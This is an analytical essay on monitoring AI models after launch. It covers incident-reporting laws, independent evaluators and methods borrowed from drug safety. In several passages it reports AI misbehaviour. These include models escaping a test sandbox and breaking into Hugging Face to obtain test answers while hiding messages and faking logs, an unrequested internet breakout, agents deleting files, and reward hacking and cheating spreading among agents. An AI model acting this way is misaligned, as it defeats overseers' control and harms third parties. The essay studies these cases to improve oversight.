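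Researchers also need usage figures to turn a count of failures into a rate. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for total use and for use by sector and region. The UK's statistics office already receives similar combined data from payment companies. If reporting is voluntary, however, the companies that respond may be the ones with the least to hide.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most don't expect a stranger to read what they write. OpenAI's study left out users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' products, its coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. These limits are reasonable for a research project, but they exclude much of the work in which a model acts on its own.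 Users with something to hide also have a reason to choose Temporary Chats.

Developers can reduce the conflict by studying groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without personal details, then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of spam accounts that nobody would have noticed by reading one conversation at a time. The minimum size protects individuals, but it can hide a harm that appears in only a handful of conversations, and after a rushed launch those conversations may matter most.

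Sentinel's design would help outsiders check how a model behaves. An outside evaluator could write the instructions for an automated reviewer, and the developer could run it on its own logs and share only the totals. The evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had used the right conversations. Unlike insurers, who have little reason to make a drug look safe, a developer has a strong reason to make its own model look safe, so someone independent would need to inspect the process.

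### Open weights

When people download a model and run it themselves, there are no central logs. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers have some usage data. But Stein and colleagues note that many small users run models on private hardware, and that it would be hard to collect data from them at scale. Download counts don't help much, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

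Fixed tests work well on open weights. The published file never changes, so anyone can repeat a test on the same model years later. But many people modify the file before they use it, and a test of the original is weak evidence about those versions. A developer that plans to publish weights after compressed testing has a strong reason to finish the missing tests first, because it can't rely on monitoring to find the problems those tests would have found.

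### The White House accord

The developer holds almost all the evidence from use and decides what to count and publish. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord meant to bring in outside scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to stop their models from breaking into computer systems.

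The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

In December the companies added deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each due to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the same day.

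Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic and other large technology companies disagree over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

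### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Some developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives terms that the evaluators have announced or that are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

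| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the grading | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
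| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees are useful because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

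Control over publication is a more serious limit. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Under its agreement, Transluce decides what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, provided it has a fixed end.

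The agreements contain some protections. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The assessors' independence varies. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Two months before the agreements, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators with no other significant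 business with the developer, full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as highly privileged employees. OpenAI's pilot doesn't provide that level of access. OpenAI also chose all four assessors, whereas a drug company cannot choose its FDA inspector.

OpenAI says the four assessors' first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The gravest risks may arise there, but this leaves OpenAI alone to measure failure rates in public conversations, which is the main gap for a model already on sale. METR's planned review of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to filling it. After a rushed launch, a developer could give one assessor the narrower job of drawing its own random sample from the logs, running its own reviewer on it under the developer's privacy rules, and publishing the number of failures along with the number of conversations.

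## Deciding which incidents must be reported, by whom and how fast

Some harms never appear in a developer's logs, because they happen after a conversation ends or on someone else's computers. The developer learns of them only if someone reports them, and the public may learn of them only if the law makes the developer disclose them. Whoever writes such a law has to decide what counts as an incident, how sure the reporter must be about its cause, who must report it and how soon. Drug regulators have decades of experience with these choices.

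### What drug companies, doctors and patients report

An American drug company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills a patient, endangers life, leads to a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events count if they could have ended that way without treatment. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it or mentions only a milder form. The company reports everything else in batches, every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

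A drug company needs only four facts to file a report: a patient, a person reporting, a suspect drug and an event. It doesn't have to believe that the drug caused the event, and filing is not an admission of blame. So little is required because nobody can tell from one case of liver failure whether a drug was responsible, while a regulator that receives forty cases from different hospitals may be able to. If every company waited for proof, nobody would see the forty cases together. As a result, the database also collects many coincidences, which someone has to sort out later.

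American doctors and patients may report to the FDA or to the company, but they don't have to. The FDA gets most of its reports through companies.

### How many harms go unreported

Voluntary reporting misses most harms. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used a more thorough method to find drug reactions, such as searching patients' records, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

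Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but not everywhere. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In the 19 studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was 85%.

These studies are now at least twenty years old, and a doctor who doesn't report a well-known rash does little damage. More recently, Alatawi and Hansen (2017) estimated how many side effects of several groups of drugs should have been reported to the FDA and compared that with the number that were. The share reported varied enormously by drug and side effect, so there is no standard multiplier for converting reports into cases. Six reports could mean 100 cases if 94% go unreported, or 40 if 85% do.

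Doctors who don't report suspected drug reactions tell researchers that they are busy, that they think only severe reactions count, or that they fear looking foolish if the drug turns out not to be the cause. People harmed by an AI model have the same reasons, and they often can't tell which model was involved, whereas a patient can read the drug's name on the packet. A month with few reports after a launch is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a reporting system that relies on users to volunteer information will probably miss most incidents.

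### A reporting system for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest proposal for applying other industries' experience of incident reporting to AI. The four Stanford researchers reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and computer security.

Under one proposal, reporting would be compulsory for the main AI developers, who know most about how their models work and fail, and voluntary for deployers and ordinary users. This is roughly the FDA's approach, which requires reports from drug companies and accepts voluntary ones from doctors. At first, developers would have to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that a model develops on its own. Milder harms would be reported voluntarily.

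Gailmard and colleagues argue for starting with narrow criteria because broad ones would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and make real threats harder to find. The agency would review the criteria regularly and widen them as it gained staff and experience. It would also send reports to existing regulators where it could. For example, a fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same researchers, adds that such a system needn't require a new agency or a large budget.

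To encourage honest reports, the proposal includes a safe harbour. A developer that reported promptly and openly would escape punitive enforcement unless it had been wilfully negligent. The proposal also suggests confidential channels and access to pooled industry data as a reward for taking part.

They concede that a narrow list may draw attention to speculative dangers and away from present ones such as bias, and that reports can't show how common a problem is without figures on use. Voluntary reporting by deployers is another weakness, because deployers often see the damage first and the evidence from medicine suggests that most of them won't report it. The EU's AI Act already goes further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities immediately when they identify a serious incident.

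### The laws so far

California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
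- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

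The EU has two sets of rules for reporting incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. For these systems, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU has moved to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before then. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it.

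| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised summary each year from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
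| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | No routine publication | Each member state decides. |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office | No routine publication | None under the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

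California requires very little information. According to SB 53's reporting section, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, the form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may pass them to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government.

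Members of the public can also report incidents through the California Office of Emergency Services portal that developers use. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The penalties are small. Every developer above the computing threshold must report, but the law firm O'Melveny describes the fines as applying to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expects a report to bring lawsuits and bad publicity may find it cheaper to risk the fine than to report.

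A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. A drug company's 15 days begin when it receives the four basic facts. In California, an AI developer's 15 days begin when it discovers a "critical safety incident", so a developer that is still debating whether the event was critical can claim that its 15 days haven't started.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of SB 53's definitions came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a closed test environment, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models found a way out to the internet, worked out that the company Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

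Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

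At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Neither explained which words of the law excluded the hack.

Most of the definition clearly does not apply, because no one died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deception, has three conditions.

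In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the models had deceived their developer, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Much stronger evidence came in late August, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

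**The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.** KQED treats the event as excluded because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

**Showing a materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. A model that can break into a company unaided might one day break into a power station, but the same could be said of almost any improvement in hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena consider the event too remote from mass injury or damage to qualify clearly. A lawyer could argue that it does qualify, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

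The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the deception clause could be read either way, which is a serious flaw in a reporting rule. The developer has to judge deception and catastrophic risk before it files, even though the report is meant to give the government the facts to judge them. Drug law avoids this problem by requiring reports on suspicion alone.

The EU's Code of Practice would have been a better fit. It requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if no one is hurt.

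### What OpenAI and lawmakers asked for afterwards

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

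OpenAI's suggested definition covers conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it leaves out a model that escapes its test environment and is caught before it reaches anyone else. It may also leave out attacks that do damage without exposing confidential information. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which wouldn't necessarily have exposed any.

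Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but the work unfinished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. That is plausible, because SB 1047's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But it too required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a very large harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack met that requirement.

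Wiener doesn't appear to have published his own amendment to SB 53. In September, he and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws instead called for an independently verified agreement among AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

The amendment came from another Democrat, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. At an October hearing on SB 53, she had promised a "comprehensive" package of bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 7 December she introduced AB 1, which would widen the definition to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent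 risk (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*).

It is reasonable to expect a developer to phone the police within one hour, but 24 hours is short for working out what a swarm of agents has done. When reporting would get in the way of fixing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a simple notice at once and a thorough report after it has dealt with the event. Similarly, under the EU's Code, a developer follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days.

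### Whether near misses should count

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Hugging Face attack did some harm, since intruders got into a company's systems, but it was a near miss for the kind of disaster SB 53 is about.

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they happen before the disaster and are more numerous. If one escape in 50 causes serious harm, a law that covers only serious harm will miss, on average, 49 escapes before the first report. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. If it had been required to report this activity, other developers could have checked their own test environments. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only days after OpenAI did, which suggests that there were escapes to find.

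For half a century, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Gailmard and colleagues credit the scheme with greatly improving the industry's safety culture.

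Near misses with an AI model are harder to define. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the user ignores the advice, that is arguably a near miss, and it may happen many times a day with a popular chatbot. An automated reviewer can also raise thousands of false alarms a day, as in the earlier example of searching 10 million conversations. A law that made developers report every such case would produce the flood of reports that Gailmard and her colleagues want to prevent.

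A duty to report near misses could also penalize the developers that look hardest for them, because they will have the most to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered only by a risk assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Developers may disclose even less if they fear a lawsuit like the one California filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

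Defining a reportable event by something anyone can observe is a known solution to the flooding problem. Gailmard and her colleagues list a separate American system that requires pilots and controllers to report near mid-air collisions. The usual test is whether two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other, so a pilot doesn't have to estimate how likely a crash was. SB 53 is narrow in the wrong way because it requires proof of harm or of greater catastrophic risk. Gailmard's list is also narrow, but it would have covered the Hugging Face attack just because it was a security breach.

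A compulsory list for AI could be equally concrete:

- A model reaches a network, account or machine that its developer had closed to it.
- A model switches off, evades or falsifies the records that people use to monitor it.
- Someone gets past all the safeguards of the public version and obtains serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

An event would count only after a person confirmed it, which removes false alarms. Behaviour during a test would be exempt only if the evaluators had specifically asked for it. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then found its own way to the wider internet. Only the unrequested internet access would be reportable.

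Developers could report milder near misses as totals every three months, alongside the summaries of internal risk assessments that California already collects from large developers on that schedule by default. The reports should stay confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness, and a prompt report should not itself be grounds for a fine. The developer would remain liable for any harm it caused. With these limits, the case for requiring developers to report near misses is stronger than the case against it.

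### A short report form

A first report should be short enough to complete while people are still dealing with the event. The form below keeps two of California's four items, the date and the short description, and adds questions mostly based on Arnold and Llerena's list. The developer would answer the first five questions within 72 hours of learning of the event, the limit that American and European rules already use for some cyber incidents and data breaches. It would answer the other four within 30 days. The right-hand column contains answers for Hugging Face, taken from public accounts.

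| Question | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| 1. When did the event happen, and when did you learn of it? | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. |
| 2. Which model and version, and which safeguards were off? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, without the filters against hacking |
| 3. What did the model do? | It left a closed test environment and broke into another company's systems to find test answers. |
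| 4. Who was harmed or exposed, and do they know? | Hugging Face, which knew. In July it was unclear whether the attackers had taken customers' or partners' data. |
| 5. Is it still happening? | No. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. |
| 6. Who noticed first? | Hugging Face, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test |
| 7. Were there earlier warnings? | OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. |
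| 8. How many runs or users were involved, and out of how many? | About 700 agents joined the attack, out of some 1,200 that had found the message board. |
| 9. What have you changed, and when will you use the model again? | OpenAI said that it needed stronger protections and monitoring during tests. |

The form has no question about the cause, because a developer that must explain an event before reporting it will report late. The regulator can use the total from question 8 to work out a rate. A member of the public would answer only questions 3 to 5 and could leave the model's name blank, as Hugging Face would have had to do on 16 July.

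The answers to questions 6 and 7 are probably the most useful and the ones companies are least likely to volunteer. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the evaluators agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A regulator with the power to require answers would not have to accept such terms.

### Stricter terms after a rushed launch

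For drugs, the 15-day reporting rule depends on whether the label already mentions the event. An AI model's closest equivalent to a label is its system card. If a developer has tested a risk properly and published a failure rate, further failures at about that rate are expected and can wait for the next summary. After compressed testing, there may be no reliable rate for comparison. Any serious event that involves a question unresolved at launch should therefore count as unexpected, however minor the developer thinks it is.

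The deadline should be shorter too. In the earlier example, a developer launches an agent on 1 March 2027 without knowing whether it ever switches off its monitoring. Suppose a customer catches it doing so on 8 March and tells the developer the same day. Under a 15-day rule, the report could arrive as late as 23 March, the day the evaluator is due to finish its tests. If the agent switches off its monitoring once in 1,000 tasks and customers run 100,000 tasks a day, it will have done so about 1,500 more times by then. A 24-hour rule would cut that to about 100. The first notice should go to the outside evaluator as well as any regulator, because the evaluator can try to reproduce the fault at once.

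Three other terms would be stricter for such a model:

- The developer would report near misses on the open questions individually and not as quarterly totals.
- It would publish a summary every week for the first two months, including weeks with nothing to report, and give the amount of use each time.
- Its contracts would require deployers to pass on serious events within 24 hours, since the law mostly leaves them free to say nothing.

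These terms would lapse one by one as the agent passed the missing tests. If it passed the monitoring test on 30 March, a later failure of that kind would fall under the ordinary rules, but failures in long conversations would stay under the strict terms until it passed that test too. This would give developers another reason to finish the tests on time.

No current law imposes these terms, so a developer would have to accept them voluntarily or because its customers insisted, as with the post-release tests.

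## Judging whether reports point to a real fault

Reports that a developer or regulator collects after a model's rushed launch may describe faults in the model, users' mistakes, bugs in a deployer's software or coincidences. Drug regulators handle a similar mix of reports in two steps. They first look for a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. Then they examine individual cases to judge whether the drug was responsible.

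### Comparing shares of reports

Reports alone can't show how often a drug causes harm, so the standard method is to check whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about other drugs.

The same arithmetic works for AI models. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Reports of deleted files | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
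| New model | a = 40 | b = 760 | 800 |
| Other models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the new model's share by the other models' share:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (40/800) / (60/6,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, dividing the reports of deleted files by all the others in each row:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (40 × 5,940) / (760 × 60) ≈ 5.2

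The two ratios are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of the reports. To see whether chance could explain the result, statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio:

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

Here it runs from 3.5 to 7.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Researchers set quite a low threshold for a signal. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of two cancer drugs, required at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, on a psoriasis drug, also required both ratios to exceed 2. If the new model had only 60 reports and three concerned deleted files, those three would be enough to pass both tests, with an interval from 1.6 to 17.1. A low threshold catches problems early but produces false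 alarms. An analyst who checks 200 kinds of harm should expect about five to pass the first test by chance.

### Why a high ratio may not mean a high risk

A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the new model deletes files five times as often as other models. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide for drug researchers, warns that these ratios normally can't establish cause, show how common a harm is, or rank drugs by risk. It cites a review of 100 published studies, many of which overstated their results in one of these ways.

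The missing information is how much people used each product. Suppose the developers disclose the number of tasks in which each model could have deleted a file. Either of the following sets of figures (also invented) would fit the same 100 reports.

| | New model | Other models | New model's rate compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the new model did 8 million tasks and the others 6 million | 5 reports per million | 10 per million | Half |
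| If the new model did 2 million tasks and the others 30 million | 20 reports per million | 2 per million | Ten times |

In the first row, the new model has the better record on deleted files. Its ratio is high only because users rarely report anything else. It has 100 reports of all kinds per million tasks, while the others have 1,000. A developer that fixes most of a model's faults will therefore raise the ratio for any fault that remains.

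Even these rates include only reported harms, and most harms probably go unreported. If the new model's users are twice as willing to report harms as other people, its rate will look twice as high as it should.

When nobody publishes usage figures, an analyst can still choose a fairer comparison. Perhaps programmers use the new model mainly as a coding agent, while most of the other models' users only chat. The analyst can then compare only the reports that involve coding agents. Suppose 39 of the new model's 700 coding-agent reports are about deleted files, compared with 55 of the other models' 1,200. The PRR falls from 5 to 1.2, and most of the signal disappears.

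Large collections of user reports about AI already exist. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 622 of them (17.2%) as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and programmers probably wrote most of them, given where they were posted. The 17.2% is a share of complaints, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents take destructive actions.

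METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller, with 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it hid. The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but 44 hand-picked cases can't be used to compare models.

### How publicity inflates reports

Suppose a newspaper reports that the new model wiped a company's database. Over the next week, 60 more users report deleted files, mostly old losses they hadn't thought worth mentioning. The new model now has 100 such reports out of 860, and its PRR rises from 5 to 11.6 although its behavior hasn't changed.

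Lawsuits can distort the figures far more. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death among users of many drugs, including the antiviral tenofovir disoproxil. Tenofovir's odds ratio was 157.9 in all reports to the FDA, but 6.33 in reports from health professionals alone. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 tenofovir cases, and health professionals only 148. The smaller ratio is still a signal, so the lawsuits exaggerated a pattern that also appeared in the professionals' reports. Removing the lawyers' reports would not have fully corrected for this, because lawyers had also encouraged many people to report, and those people did so as ordinary consumers.

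An analyst can calculate the ratio separately for reports that arrived before and after the news story. AI has no close equivalent of the health professional, but reports that include a log of what the model did could serve the same purpose.

Some harms also get more publicity than others. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants*, a November 2026 study of children and adolescents, warns that people may report striking events such as suicidal behaviour more readily than less noticeable ones. A wiped database will similarly attract more reports than a spreadsheet with one wrong total, even if wrong totals do more damage overall.

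*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists three other distortions:

- Reports often surge just after a launch and then fall. A new model's first month is therefore best compared with its predecessor's first month.
- Attention to one drug can bring in more reports about similar drugs. A scandal over one coding agent could do the same to its rivals.
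- A notorious product can hide a problem in another one. If a rival with a known deletion bug added 500 reports of deleted files to the comparison group, the new model's PRR would drop from 5 to about 0.6.

### How drug assessors judge the cause

Once a signal looks worth pursuing, assessors read the individual cases. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022) describe how assessors do this at the FDA, where both work. Assessors often begin with a case definition, a list of the features that a true case should have. They then check the timing, because a drug can't have caused liver failure that began before the first dose. They also look for other explanations, such as a second medicine or the disease itself.

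Another test is to see what happens when the patient stops taking the drug. If a rash clears up within days and comes back when the patient starts taking it again, the drug is the likely cause. Doctors seldom restart a drug deliberately after a serious reaction, though, and the test can't help with deaths and other permanent harm.

No formula combines these clues. According to Ball and Dal Pan, the FDA still relies mainly on expert judgement, and some reports contain too little information for anyone to judge. One study they cite compared a computer program's judgements about cause with those of safety staff at the drug company Roche. Agreement between them was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

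### Rerunning the model

An investigator can give a model the same input a thousand times, which isn't possible when testing a pill on a patient. Repetition is useful because a model usually generates words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different results.

In the invented case, an evaluator could take one of the 40 reports and rebuild the user's files in a closed copy. Suppose the new model deletes files it should have kept in 30 of 1,000 runs, and the previous model does so in 3. That difference is too large to be chance. The evaluator could then change one thing at a time to look for the cause. Suppose the deployer had told the agent to "tidy up when finished". If removing those words cuts the deletions from 30 to 2, the instruction is part of the cause, and putting it back should bring the deletions back. Drug assessors use the same test when they look at what happens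 after a patient stops and restarts a drug, but the evaluator can repeat it as often as necessary without hurting anyone.

The 3% failure rate applies only to that task. The evaluator chose the task because it had already gone wrong, so the rate across all tasks is probably much lower. The developer would have to search its logs to find out how often users set similar tasks.

A reported fault may be real even if an evaluator can't reproduce it. By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to one in 100 is still plausible after 300 clean runs. Small changes in wording can also change the result. *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat, and found that results depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased. An evaluator should rerun the user's exact words first and then try variations.

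A log of the commands that an agent ran is much better evidence of what happened than the agent's own account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, about models that broke the rules of its cyber tests. The models did not always admit it when researchers asked, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, an article by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. The models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

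### Harms that are hard to reproduce

To reproduce a reported failure, an evaluator needs the same model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions as in the original session. The user who files the report rarely knows any of these, and the developer may not know what access the deployer gave the agent. Without the deployer's help, the evaluator may test a safer set-up and wrongly conclude that the model has no fault.

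Other agents can also contribute to a fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. An evaluator who reruns one agent alone could therefore miss a fault that appears when the agent works in a team. To reproduce it, the evaluator would need to restore everything the agent had read, including what its teammates wrote on earlier tasks.

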